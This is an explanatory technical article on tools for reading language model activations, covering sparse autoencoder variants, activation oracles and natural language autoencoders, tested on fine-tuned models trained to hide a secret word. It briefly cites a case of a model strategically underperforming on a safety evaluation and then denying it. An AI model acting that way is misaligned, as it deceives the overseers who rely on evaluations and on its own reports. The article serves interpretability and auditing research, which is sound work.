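# Sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and other tools for explaining what a language model does from its activations

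## What has to be explained, and what the tools work on

A large language model predicts how a text continues. To do this, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, which can carry information that never appears in its output. Interpretability researchers build tools that turn activations into something a person can read. The best known, popular since about 2023, is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Newer tools use a second language model to interpret activations. An activation oracle answers questions about activations in plain words, and a natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes a short description of an activation.

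Asking a model about itself is a poor substitute for examining its activations. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) cites a documented case in which OpenAI's o3 strategically underperformed on a fictional safety evaluation and then denied it when asked. Such cases are hard to study because nobody can be sure what the right explanation is, so researchers also build models with a secret that the researchers know in advance.

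### A model with a secret word

One such model plays the board game Taboo. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 9B (trained it further on a narrow set of examples) to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the training conversations, each three to five turns long. The user in these conversations asks for hints or guesses wrong but never guesses right, so the word appears in neither the training data nor the prompt. The model can get better at the task only by inferring the word from the hints. The training also discourages it from confirming a correct guess. The team made 20 of these models, each with a different common noun, such as "smile" or "dance", as its secret word.

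An investigator receives the finished model and has to name the secret word. In the follow-up work, Cywiński and colleagues used a smaller language model as the investigator. They told it that a secret word exists, showed it the evidence a tool had extracted, and allowed it one guess. Asking the finished model for the word directly mostly fails, but its activations should contain the word, because the model could hardly produce fitting hints without representing it somewhere.

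The example is a toy, and a reader can sometimes guess the word from the hints without any tool. Fine-tuning on a few hundred narrow examples can also leave artificial traces in the activations, which would make tools that read activations look better than they are. The follow-up models were therefore trained on ten times as much unrelated chat data as secret-word data. Despite these limits, the example is useful because every tool can be tested on the same question, and the answer is known.

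### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. These vectors then go through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer does not replace the vector it receives. It reads the vector, computes an update and adds it:

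$$h^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)} + \text{update}^{(l)}$$

Here $h^{(l)}$ is the vector for one token after layer $l$. This running sum is called the residual stream, and each token has its own. In each update, attention first brings in information from earlier tokens. A block of neurons then computes weighted sums of the numbers in the stream and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the final vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

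"Activation" can mean any intermediate value in this process, but the tools mostly work on the residual stream vector at one layer for one token. This vector holds 768 numbers in GPT-2 small and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, two open models that researchers often use for such experiments. An investigator can save the vector for every token at every layer while the Taboo model writes a hint about smiling. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a post for a general audience, calls activations "long lists of numbers", and the numbers have no labels.

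### Why single neurons are hard to read

Looking for a single neuron that stands for "smile" rarely works, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, give the example of a neuron that responds to pictures of both cats and cars. Looking for a single number in the residual stream works no better, since nothing in the architecture ties a concept to any one of them.

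A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature an overlapping combination of neurons. (A feature is, loosely, a basic unit of what the network represents.) A space with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. These directions interfere with one another, so a strong signal along one also appears weakly along others. This interference is tolerable when features are sparse, meaning that only a few are present at any moment.

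Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in 2022 with a toy network that Bereska and Gavves reproduce. Five input features $x$ have to pass through a hidden vector of only two numbers, $h = Wx$, and come out again as

$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b),$$

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training penalises the error on each feature in proportion to its importance. When all five features are usually present, the network keeps the two most important and drops the rest. When each is absent 90 percent of the time, it fits all five into the two dimensions at angles to one another, and the ReLU removes much of the interference.

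Superposition alone would not make activations readable. The tools also need features to be directions, which is what the linear representation hypothesis claims. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, break it into two parts: a combination of concepts corresponds to the sum of their vectors, and the intensity of a concept corresponds to the length of its vector. An activation would then look roughly like

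$$h \approx f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + f_3 d_3 + \dots$$

with one direction $d_i$ for each concept and a strength $f_i$ that is zero for most of them. In the Taboo model, one term might be "smile", another "giving a hint", another something about grammar.

How much of this is true remains open. There is plenty of support for the claim that some concepts are linear, but the stronger claim that all of them are appears to be false for at least some models. Engels and colleagues found that language models place the days of the week and the months of the year on circles, and use the circles to do calendar arithmetic. A point on a circle needs two dimensions, so an SAE, whose dictionary consists of single directions, is poorly suited to structure like this.

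### Probes, the logit lens and steering

Three simple methods already get something out of activations, and the more elaborate tools borrow from them or compete with them.

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on activations to detect a property they have chosen beforehand. It needs labelled examples, so the Taboo investigator would have to train a separate probe for every candidate word. The choice of property also affects whether a linear probe works. In a model that plays the board game Othello, researchers at first could read the position only with a nonlinear probe, because they had labelled the pieces black and white. When Nanda and colleagues relabelled them as the player's own and the opponent's, a linear probe was enough. A successful probe shows only that the information is present in the activation, not that the model uses it.

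The logit lens needs no training. It applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers, to show which next token is already likely. In the Taboo model whose word is "smile", Cywiński and colleagues found that the probability of "smile" rises sharply around layers 30 to 37, often on tokens such as "a" or "the", although the model never writes the word. The method suits a one-word secret well, but it would not show a hidden objective that takes a sentence to describe as clearly. As Sharkey and colleagues note, the lens also captures only a vector's direct effect on the output and misses its effects through later layers.

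Steering changes the activation instead of reading it. The researcher adds a vector while the model runs and watches what the model writes. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, write the operation as

$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha \, \|h\| \, \frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|},$$

where $\Delta$ is the direction to add and $\alpha$ sets its size relative to the activation. If adding a supposed "smile" direction to an ordinary model made it bring up smiling, that would be causal evidence about the direction, which a probe cannot supply. The evidence has its own weakness. Large interventions can push a model outside anything it met in training, and its behaviour there may reveal little about how it normally works.

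### Two questions that sort the tools

The remaining tools all involve training a further network to do the explaining. It helps to ask two things about each. What does the training reward: a faithful copy of the activation, the right output from the model, or right answers to questions? And does the explanation come as sparse latents or as sentences? (A latent is one entry in the learned dictionary, with its direction and its strength on a given token.)

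In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) introduced the end-to-end SAE, which keeps the dictionary but changes the training objective. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) passed the output of a sparse dictionary to a language model that answers questions. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) gave the activations directly to the answering model, without a dictionary.

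| Tool | What the training rewards | Form of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | A rebuilt activation close to the original | Sparse latents that need labels afterwards |
| End-to-end SAE | An unchanged next-token prediction when the rebuilt activation replaces the original | Sparse latents that need labels afterwards |
| Predictive concept decoder (PCD) | Predicting the text that follows, then correct answers about the target model | Sentences based on a short list of sparse latents |
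| NLA | A rebuilt activation close to the original | Sentences |
| Activation oracle | Correct answers to questions about activations | Sentences |

(The target model is the one whose behaviour needs explaining.)

The Taboo model illustrates the difference in form. Cywiński and colleagues ran a ready-made SAE with about 16,000 latents on layer 32 of the "smile" model. Latent 9936, which corresponds to the secret word, was strongly active on many tokens of the response. Someone still has to pick it out from the other active latents and work out what it stands for. Karvonen and colleagues instead give the oracle an activation from the start of the assistant's turn and ask for the secret word. The oracle outputs a word, which may be wrong.

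Anthropic, several of whose researchers worked on the oracles, notes that an SAE can in principle decompose the whole activation and so reveal things nobody thought to ask about. An oracle answers only the question it is given, and it may also make inferences that the target model did not. For example, the target model's activations might encode several facts suggesting that a user is Irish without encoding that conclusion. An oracle trained to guess demographics might draw the conclusion itself and report it as something the target model had represented. A linear probe or an SAE has much less capacity to make this mistake.

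The PCD tries to provide both forms of explanation, a list of concepts and a sentence. Its encoder reduces each activation to 16 active concepts out of 32,768, without access to the question, and its decoder has to answer from those concepts alone. A reader can then check the sentence against the list. Its training also uses two kinds of reward. In the first stage, the decoder learns to predict the next stretch of real web text, which stands in for the target model's output. Huang and colleagues also tried training it to match the model's actual predictions and got slightly worse results.

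It would be easy to conclude that the field has two camps, with dictionaries and reconstruction on one side and talking explainers on the other. The NLA does not fit that picture. It has two halves: a verbalizer, which turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$, and a reconstructor AR, which turns the text back into a vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the pair to minimise the average of

$$\|h - \text{AR}(z)\|^2 .$$

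The objective for natural language autoencoders (NLAs) becomes the ordinary SAE objective if you replace $\text{AR}(z)$ with the output of an SAE and add a penalty for using many latents. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes NLAs as replacing the SAE's learned dictionary with ordinary English. NLA training also differs in that it rescales activations to length one, so *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) writes the reward as $-2(1 - \cos(h, \text{AR}(z)))$, which depends only on the angle between the original activation $h$ and its reconstruction $\text{AR}(z)$.

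Like the SAE, the NLA can learn from any text, whereas the oracle's question-and-answer training needs activations about which researchers already know the answer, and nobody knows the answer for most of what an activation contains. The oracles partly get around this with an extra task, predicting the tokens before or after an activation, which can use any text. The NLA also shares the SAE's weakness. A small reconstruction error means that the vector can be recovered closely from the description, but it doesn't establish that the target model uses the information or that each sentence in the description is true.

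### What "end-to-end" refers to

The phrase "end-to-end" often causes confusion because different groups use it to mean different things. Braun and colleagues use it to describe a loss, the quantity that training reduces. They insert the SAE's reconstructed activation into the target model, run the remaining layers with their weights frozen, and compare the resulting prediction with the original one. They then backpropagate the error through those layers to the SAE. The trained SAE still provides a dictionary of unlabelled directions.

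*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, an essay from the group behind the PCD, uses "end-to-end" more broadly, to mean training an AI assistant on a task that has a checkable outcome and that the assistant could do well only by learning something about another network's internals. Examples include predicting the effect of an intervention and finding the neurons whose removal switches a given behaviour on or off. The essay also requires that people be able to access what the assistant has learned, for instance through a bottleneck like the PCD's list of concepts. The loss does not have to pass through the target model's later layers.

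Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use "end-to-end" to describe a whole audit, in which an automated investigator receives a deliberately misaligned model and must find the root cause of its misbehaviour. Any tool can contribute to such an audit, including an SAE trained with a plain reconstruction loss. By this standard, the Taboo test covers only the last step of an investigation, because the investigator starts out knowing that there is a secret and that it is a single word.

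## Training a sparse autoencoder: the loss and its variants

To study the "smile" model, Cywiński and colleagues used an SAE that others had already trained. Training an SAE requires no labels. The researcher feeds the target model a large body of text, saves the activation at one layer for every token, and trains the SAE to rebuild each activation from a few latents. Researchers have proposed several ways to limit how many latents the SAE uses for each activation, and the choice affects which latents an investigator later finds.

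### The basic loss and shrinkage

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation $h$ into a list of strengths, one for each latent, and the decoder adds up the latents' directions in those proportions. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, take as their baseline a design by Bricken and colleagues from 2023:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{h} = b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots$$

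The offset $b$ centres the activations, and $W_{\text{enc}}$ holds one row of weights for each latent. An SAE has many more latents than the activation has numbers. For GPT-2 small, it might use 12,288 latents to describe 768 numbers.

With so many latents available, the network could rebuild the activation by switching on hundreds of them at once, which would explain nothing. The loss therefore charges for their use:

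$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \,(f_1 + f_2 + \dots)$$

The sum in brackets is the L1 norm of the strengths, and $\lambda$ sets how much reconstruction error to trade for a lower sum. Researchers would rather penalize the number of active latents, whose average over tokens is the L0. But that number stays flat between jumps, so gradient descent, which improves the weights in small steps, can't reduce it directly. Researchers penalize the L1 norm instead because it changes smoothly.

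Training can lower the L1 penalty without making fewer features active. Halving every feature's strength and doubling the length of its direction halves the penalty but leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing the length of each direction at one.

A second problem is harder to fix, and a single latent is enough to show it. Suppose that the activation is just a number $x$ and the latent's direction is 1, so the reconstruction equals the strength $f$. Training then minimises

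$$(x - f)^2 + \lambda f .$$

The derivative with respect to $f$ is $-2(x - f) + \lambda$, which is zero at

$$f = x - \frac{\lambda}{2} .$$

With an activation of $x = 2$ and an L1 penalty weight of $\lambda = 0.5$, the best latent strength $f$ is 1.75, although 2 would rebuild the activation perfectly. This systematic underestimate is called shrinkage. Every active latent loses the same $\lambda/2$, so weak latents lose the largest share of their strength. With the same $\lambda$, a true strength of 0.5 becomes 0.25, and anything below 0.25 becomes zero. A TopK SAE limits the number of active latents instead of penalising their strengths. Training then minimises only $(x - f)^2$ for an active latent, so the best strength is 2.

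Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to correct the shrinkage by scaling the strengths back up. They took an SAE trained on a one-layer language model, froze its directions, and learned only a new scale and shift for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap to the redesigned SAE they were proposing. Evidently the L1 penalty also leads training to worse directions, which rescaling can't fix.

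### Gated SAEs

Their redesign starts from the observation that the encoder does two jobs: it detects which latents are present and it estimates how strong each one is. Only detection needs a sparsity penalty. A Gated SAE gives each job its own scores, $z_{\text{gate}}$ and $z_{\text{mag}}$, which are both linear functions of the activation:

$$f = \mathbf{1}[z_{\text{gate}} > 0] \odot \text{ReLU}(z_{\text{mag}})$$

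The first factor is one for each latent that the gate lets through and zero for the others, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The L1 penalty now falls on the gate's scores alone. One difficulty remains, which is that the step from zero to one passes no gradient back to the gate. The loss therefore has a third term, which requires the gate's own positive scores to rebuild the activation through a frozen copy of the decoder:

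$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \,\|\text{ReLU}(z_{\text{gate}})\|_1 + \|h - \hat{h}_{\text{frozen}}(\text{ReLU}(z_{\text{gate}}))\|^2$$

Gated SAEs showed essentially no shrinkage, but they are more complex than ordinary SAEs. Each training step runs the decoder twice and needs about 50 percent more compute than a step for an ordinary SAE of the same width. Gated SAEs add few parameters because the two scores share most of their weights.

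### TopK SAEs and dead latents

A simpler way to get rid of shrinkage is to drop the penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained SAEs at OpenAI that keep the $k$ highest scores on each token and set the rest to zero:

$$f = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat{h}\|^2$$

The L0 is now $k$ by construction, so there is no need to tune $\lambda$ to reach a target L0. To check for shrinkage, the team kept the same latents active and found the strengths that would best reconstruct the activation. These were higher on average than the encoder's strengths for ReLU SAEs, but showed no such bias for TopK SAEs.

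A latent that never reaches the top $k$ contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so its weights get no gradient from the reconstruction loss and it may never become active again. Researchers call such latents dead; Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead once it has not activated for 10 million tokens. ReLU SAEs also have dead latents. In an Anthropic SAE with 34 million latents, only 12 million were alive. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 percent of latents were dead when no countermeasures were used.

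They used two countermeasures. They started training with the encoder's weights equal to the transpose of the decoder's, and they added an auxiliary loss that gives dead latents something to do. Let $e = h - \hat{h}$ be the part of the activation that the live latents failed to rebuild. The auxiliary loss takes the highest-scoring dead latents, usually 512 of them, builds a reconstruction $\hat{e}$ from these alone, and adds

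$$\alpha \,\|e - \hat{e}\|^2$$

to the total, with $\alpha$ usually 1/32. Dead latents thus receive a gradient towards whatever is still missing. In the team's largest SAE, with 16 million latents trained on GPT-4, only 7 percent were dead, which is still more than a million latents.

A drawback of TopK is that every token gets exactly $k$ latents, whether it carries a lot of information or almost none. The SAE also adapts to the $k$ used in training. When Gao and colleagues raised $k$ on a trained SAE, the error fell slightly and then rose a lot. Training on a weighted sum of the losses for $k$ and $4k$ removed this problem but made the SAE slightly worse at the original $k$.

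### BatchTopK and JumpReLU

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, relaxed the limit from each token to the whole batch. For a batch of $n$ tokens, the SAE keeps the $n \times k$ highest scores wherever they fall. If $Z$ holds all the scores in the batch and $\tau(Z)$ is the lowest score to survive, then

$$\text{BatchTopK}(Z) = Z \odot \mathbf{1}[Z \ge \tau(Z)] .$$

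The average is still $k$ latents per token, but individual tokens can differ widely. In tests, some tokens used a single latent and others more than 80. Many of the tokens with few latents were the beginning-of-text marker, which carries little information. A TopK SAE would have used $k$ latents on each of these markers.

This makes the latents active on one token depend on which other tokens share its batch, which would be unacceptable when explaining a particular response. After training, the researchers therefore replace the batch rule with a fixed threshold $\theta$, which they estimate by taking the lowest score kept in each batch and averaging over many batches.

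A JumpReLU SAE learns such thresholds directly, one for each latent. The function is

$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a "smile" latent has a pre-activation of 2 when the concept is present but sometimes reaches 0.3 when it is absent. A ReLU passes the 0.3 through as a false positive. Lowering the bias by 0.3 removes the false positive but also reduces the 2 to 1.7. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 sets the 0.3 to 0 and leaves the 2 unchanged.

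Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, train these SAEs with a penalty on the number of active latents itself:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \,\|f\|_0$$

In the one-latent example, keeping a latent of strength $x$ reduces the reconstruction error by $x^2$ and adds a penalty of $\lambda$. Keeping it therefore lowers the loss when $x$ exceeds $\sqrt{\lambda}$, and its strength then stays at $x$ because the penalty does not depend on strength.

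The obstacle is the missing gradient that led earlier researchers to L1. For a single token, nudging a threshold changes nothing unless it crosses that token's score. Averaged over many tokens, however, the loss does change smoothly, because a slightly higher threshold switches off the few tokens whose scores lie just above it. The team estimates this slope with a straight-through estimator, an artificial derivative that stands in for the real one during training. With $H$ as the step function that counts a latent as active, they use

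$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta} H(z - \theta) \approx \begin{cases} -1/\varepsilon & \text{if } |z - \theta| < \varepsilon/2 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

and a similar rule for the JumpReLU itself. Only tokens near the threshold move it. A very small $\varepsilon$ catches too few tokens and makes the estimate noisy, while a large one biases it. They settled on 0.001 for activations scaled to a standard size.

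A drawback of JumpReLU is that researchers can't set the L0 in advance, so they have to train several SAEs with different $\lambda$ and measure the L0 of each. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs also have more latents that are active on over 10 percent of tokens than Gated SAEs do, and these latents tend to be hard to interpret. However, they make up less than 0.06 percent of the latents in an SAE with 131,000, or around 80.

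*Sparse but Wrong* (August 2025) describes BatchTopK and JumpReLU as the state of the art. Its training recipe for JumpReLU adds a term to revive dead latents, which was not in the original version.

### Matryoshka SAEs, splitting and absorption

Every variant described so far aims to reconstruct the activation more accurately with fewer latents. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) argue that this goal is partly flawed, because the sparsest description of an activation does not necessarily use the concepts the target model uses.

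Ideally, a sparse autoencoder would represent the name "Lily" in a children's story with two active latents, one for female words in general and one for this name. But it can also use a single "Lily" latent whose direction includes the female part. This gives an equally good reconstruction with one fewer active latent, so training favours it. The general latent then activates on female words except "Lily". This is called feature absorption. In feature splitting, the general latent disappears altogether, as when separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks replace one for "punctuation mark". A related distortion, feature composition, merges independent concepts that occur together, so that the dictionary contains "red triangle" but neither "red" nor "triangle".

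Bussmann and colleagues observed the Lily case in a small model trained on simple stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one that fired on "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not fire on "Lily", which had its own latent instead. An investigator who checked only the general latent could wrongly conclude that the model does not treat Lily as female. Widening the dictionary can make it worse, because more latents create more opportunities for such distortions.

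A Matryoshka SAE, named after the nested Russian dolls, puts the latents in a fixed order and requires several prefixes of the list to rebuild the activation on their own. If $\hat{h}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents only, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|h - \hat{h}_m\|^2 + \alpha \,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}},$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is a list of sizes that ends with the full dictionary and the last term is the auxiliary loss for dead latents. Suppose the general female latent sits early in the list and the Lily latent late. The short prefix has to rebuild "Lily" without the Lily latent, so a hole in the general latent would now raise the loss.

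The team tested this on artificial data with known features. They arranged the features in a tree, with a child present only if its parent was, and gave each one a direction in a 20-dimensional space. An ordinary SAE with the right number of latents failed to detect parents whenever their children were present. The Matryoshka SAE recovered both, with only slight overlap between them. This demonstrates the mechanism clearly, but the data had exactly the hierarchy that the method is designed for.

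The nested loss slightly worsens reconstruction, makes training somewhat slower and requires the researcher to choose the prefix sizes. It may also make dead latents more common. On synthetic data, *SynthSAEBench* (2026) found more dead latents in BatchTopK SAEs at a low L0, and even more in Matryoshka versions, despite the auxiliary loss. Many of these latents still fired very rarely, which suggests that training had converged to a poor solution. Adapting the auxiliary loss to the nested prefixes made dead latents less common.

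Matryoshka training works with any of the encoders. *Mind the Tail* (October 2026), a paper on vision models, trains ReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, all with the nested loss and ten prefixes.

### What the comparisons measure

The standard way of comparing SAEs is to plot reconstruction error against L0. The better SAE has a lower error at the same L0.

| Comparison | Target models | Reported result |
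|---|---|---|
| Gated against ReLU with L1 | Pythia-2.8B, Gemma-7B | Half the L0 at many sites, for an equal effect on the model's predictions |
| TopK against ReLU and Gated | GPT-2 small, GPT-4 family | Better than ReLU, comparable to Gated |
| JumpReLU against Gated and TopK | Gemma 2 9B | Consistently better than Gated, equal to TopK or slightly better |
| BatchTopK against TopK and JumpReLU | GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B | Lower error than both |
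| Matryoshka against standard SAEs | Gemma 2 2B | Slightly higher error, much less absorption |

In every row, the team that proposed the new variant ran the comparison, so small differences deserve little weight. Moving away from the plain L1 penalty clearly helped, but the ranking among the later variants is less certain and depends on the measure. When Bussmann and colleagues tested BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B, it had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU at every L0 they tried. But when they put the rebuilt activations back into the model, JumpReLU did less damage to next-token prediction at $k = 32$ and $k = 64$.

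This second test is closer to what an explanation needs, because it counts errors by their effect on the output. (The end-to-end SAEs of Braun and colleagues go further and train on that effect directly.) Even here, the choice of scale can flatter the result. A common score, "loss recovered", compares the damage from the SAE with the damage from replacing the activation with zeros:

$$1 - \frac{\text{loss with SAE} - \text{normal loss}}{\text{loss with zeros} - \text{normal loss}}$$

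Zeroing the residual stream damages a model's predictions so much that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. The GPT-4 SAE of Gao and colleagues scores 98.2 percent by this comparison. But with the SAE inserted, GPT-4 predicts text only as well as a language model trained with about 10 percent of GPT-4's training compute.

Gao and colleagues themselves point out a more fundamental problem with judging SAEs by plotting error against L0. An SAE with unlimited width could give every possible activation its own latent. It would reconstruct every activation perfectly with an L0 of one, but it would be useless as an explanation. Evaluating an SAE therefore also requires some measure of how useful its latents are.

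Human raters have not found clear differences in interpretability between the variants. In the Gated SAE team's blinded study of 342 latents from Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B, raters found Gated latents at least comparable to ordinary ones, with a slight advantage that could have been due to chance. In the JumpReLU study, raters found randomly chosen latents from JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs similarly interpretable.

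Practical tasks show larger differences. Bussmann and colleagues report that wider SAEs reach a lower training loss but often do worse on downstream tasks. SAEBench, a benchmark that Karvonen and colleagues published in 2025, measures how well SAEs detect concepts, separate related concepts and allow targeted removal of knowledge, among other things. They mainly found that better reconstruction at a given L0 did not reliably improve performance on such measures. Matryoshka SAEs were slightly worse at reconstruction but much better at separating concepts, and this advantage grew with width. The Matryoshka paper also reports better results on detecting concepts from a few latents and on erasing a chosen concept. Karvonen is an author of both papers, so their results are not fully independent. Whether any of these latents beat random baselines is a separate question.

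For explaining behaviour, these results are a reason to prefer a Matryoshka SAE over a variant with slightly better reconstruction. They do not show that the latent for any particular concept is intact.

### The shape that each encoder assumes

An SAE can also miss a concept because its encoder cannot separate that concept from everything else. With a ReLU or JumpReLU encoder, a latent is active when a weighted sum of the activation's numbers exceeds a fixed value. The activations that meet this condition fill a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary, so the latent can single out a concept only if a flat boundary separates it from everything else.

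A TopK latent is active only when its score is among the k highest, so the region of inputs that activate it depends on angles and has a more flexible shape. But TopK uses the same number of latents for every concept, which assumes that all concepts have the same number of dimensions. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives these hidden assumptions from the encoders' formulas and tests whether encoders do worse when the assumptions are violated.

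In one experiment, points in a plane formed clusters, each standing for a concept. A straight line could separate a cluster far from the centre from the rest, but not one near the centre. Latents were scored by F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on a separable cluster but never exceeded about 0.5 on an inseparable one.

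Another experiment used five clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained at least 80 percent of the variation in a cluster only when $k$ was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions, while ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs used more latents for clusters with more dimensions. By the same reasoning, BatchTopK should handle concepts with different numbers of dimensions, but it still has a flat boundary because it applies a fixed threshold after training.

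Hindupur and colleagues also built SpaDE, an SAE without these two assumptions, which scores a latent by the distance between the activation and a learned prototype. It detected both kinds of cluster perfectly. But it assumes that distance separates concepts, and it can split one concept into needlessly specific pieces, and they do not present it as the best SAE.

It is hard to say how much this matters for language models. The experiments used mutually exclusive concepts, whereas superposition involves many concepts sharing one activation. Outside artificial data, the tests covered DINOv2, which is a vision model, and a two-layer transformer trained on a formal grammar. Still, language models do have some concepts of this difficult kind, such as the days of the week, which they represent in a circle. Two SAEs with the same L0 and error may therefore fail on different concepts, so it is reasonable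 to try another type of SAE when an expected concept is missing.

### The amortisation gap

Even with a perfect dictionary, the encoder can get the strengths wrong. A classical method called sparse coding searches for the best sparse description of each activation separately. An SAE replaces this search with one quick calculation, using the same trained encoder for all activations, which is called amortising the search. O'Neill and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that this shortcut loses accuracy even where a search could recover the right answer, and they call the loss the amortisation gap.

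An example with three directions in a plane shows why. Let $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ lie 120 degrees apart, and let one or two of them be present at strength 1. Each of the six combinations gives a different activation, so a search can always identify the combination. A ReLU encoder computes the strength of the first latent as $w \cdot h + \beta$ wherever this is positive. This strength should be 1 for $d_1$, $d_1 + d_2$ and $d_1 + d_3$. Adding $d_2$ or $d_3$ to $d_1$ must therefore leave $w \cdot h$ unchanged, so $w$ must be at right angles to both. In a plane, that is possible only if $w$ is zero. The encoder then gives a strength of 1 to every activation, including those that do not contain $d_1$.

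The general theorem covers any number of features in a space with fewer dimensions, as long as at least two can be active together and a search could recover them. *AbsTopK* (2025) gives a compatible account, in which a ReLU, JumpReLU or TopK encoder amounts to the first step of an iterative search. Further steps would give more accurate feature strengths but require more computation.

O'Neill and Klindt compared sparse coding with an SAE on generated data with 16 features, 3 active at a time, in 8 dimensions. When both methods had to learn the dictionary as well as the feature strengths, the strengths recovered by sparse coding had a correlation with the true ones more than 10 percent higher than the SAE's. The researchers then trained two autoencoders on activations from GPT-2 small, one with the usual encoder and one whose encoder had an extra hidden layer. At an L0 of about 40, the extra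 layer lowered the reconstruction error from 6.2 to 5.1 percent of the error from always predicting the average activation. In an automated test of 200 latents from each, the two sets were about equally interpretable.

However, both models used the old L1 loss, and around 70 percent of their latents were dead, so the comparison is weak evidence about a well-trained BatchTopK or JumpReLU SAE. Researchers have also kept the encoder simple because a powerful one might extract features that are recoverable from the activation in principle but that the target model never uses. O'Neill and Klindt consider this worry overcautious, since activations are the product of many layers of computation. Equal interpretability does not rule this out, because a latent can be easy to describe and still play no part in what the model does.

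### Averaging over a whole turn

All the SAEs above explain one token at a time. Someone auditing a 500-token reply at an L0 of 50 therefore has 25,000 latent activations to go through, many of which concern punctuation, grammar or particular words. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Der, Kamath and Thompson reduce this number with a turn-averaged SAE. They average the residual stream over all the tokens in a user or assistant turn and train an SAE to reconstruct the average. The same reply then has about 50 active latents in total.

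One per-token SAE and one turn-averaged SAE were trained on the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, using a large collection of real chats. In one example, the user asks for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and the model incorrectly answers 95. The per-token SAE's strongest latents related to digits and arithmetic. The turn-averaged SAE's strongest latent related to incorrect answers in number puzzles, which is much closer to what an auditor would want to know.

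The team then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare the turn-averaged and per-token latents on other turns. It identified the right turn among ten candidates 74 percent of the time from the active turn-averaged latents and 95 percent of the time from the per-token ones, which often reveal specific words. Asked which set described a turn more completely, it chose the turn-averaged latents 77 percent of the time. Anthropic asks readers to treat these posts like preliminary results at a lab meeting, and a model's preference between two descriptions is weak evidence that either is correct.

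If the target model represents something at only one token of a 500-token reply, averaging reduces it to one five-hundredth of its strength. The method should work for something that persists through a reply, such as the Taboo model's secret word, whose latent was active on many tokens. It seems poorly suited to finding the point at which a model's decision changed. For that, an auditor could use the turn-averaged SAE to find suspicious turns and then examine those turns token by token.

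### Choosing the layer, width, L0 and training data

Whatever the variant, four choices remain, and the loss curve alone will not show whether they were right.

Gao and colleagues chose a layer five sixths of the way into GPT-4 and three quarters of the way into GPT-2 small. They wanted a layer late enough for the model to have computed many features, but not so late that the activations mainly serve to predict the next token. If most latents stand for the word that is about to appear, the layer is probably too late. If an expected concept is missing from the latents, a linear probe on the same layer can help find the reason. If the probe can't detect the concept either, the problem is probably the choice of layer; otherwise, it is probably the SAE.

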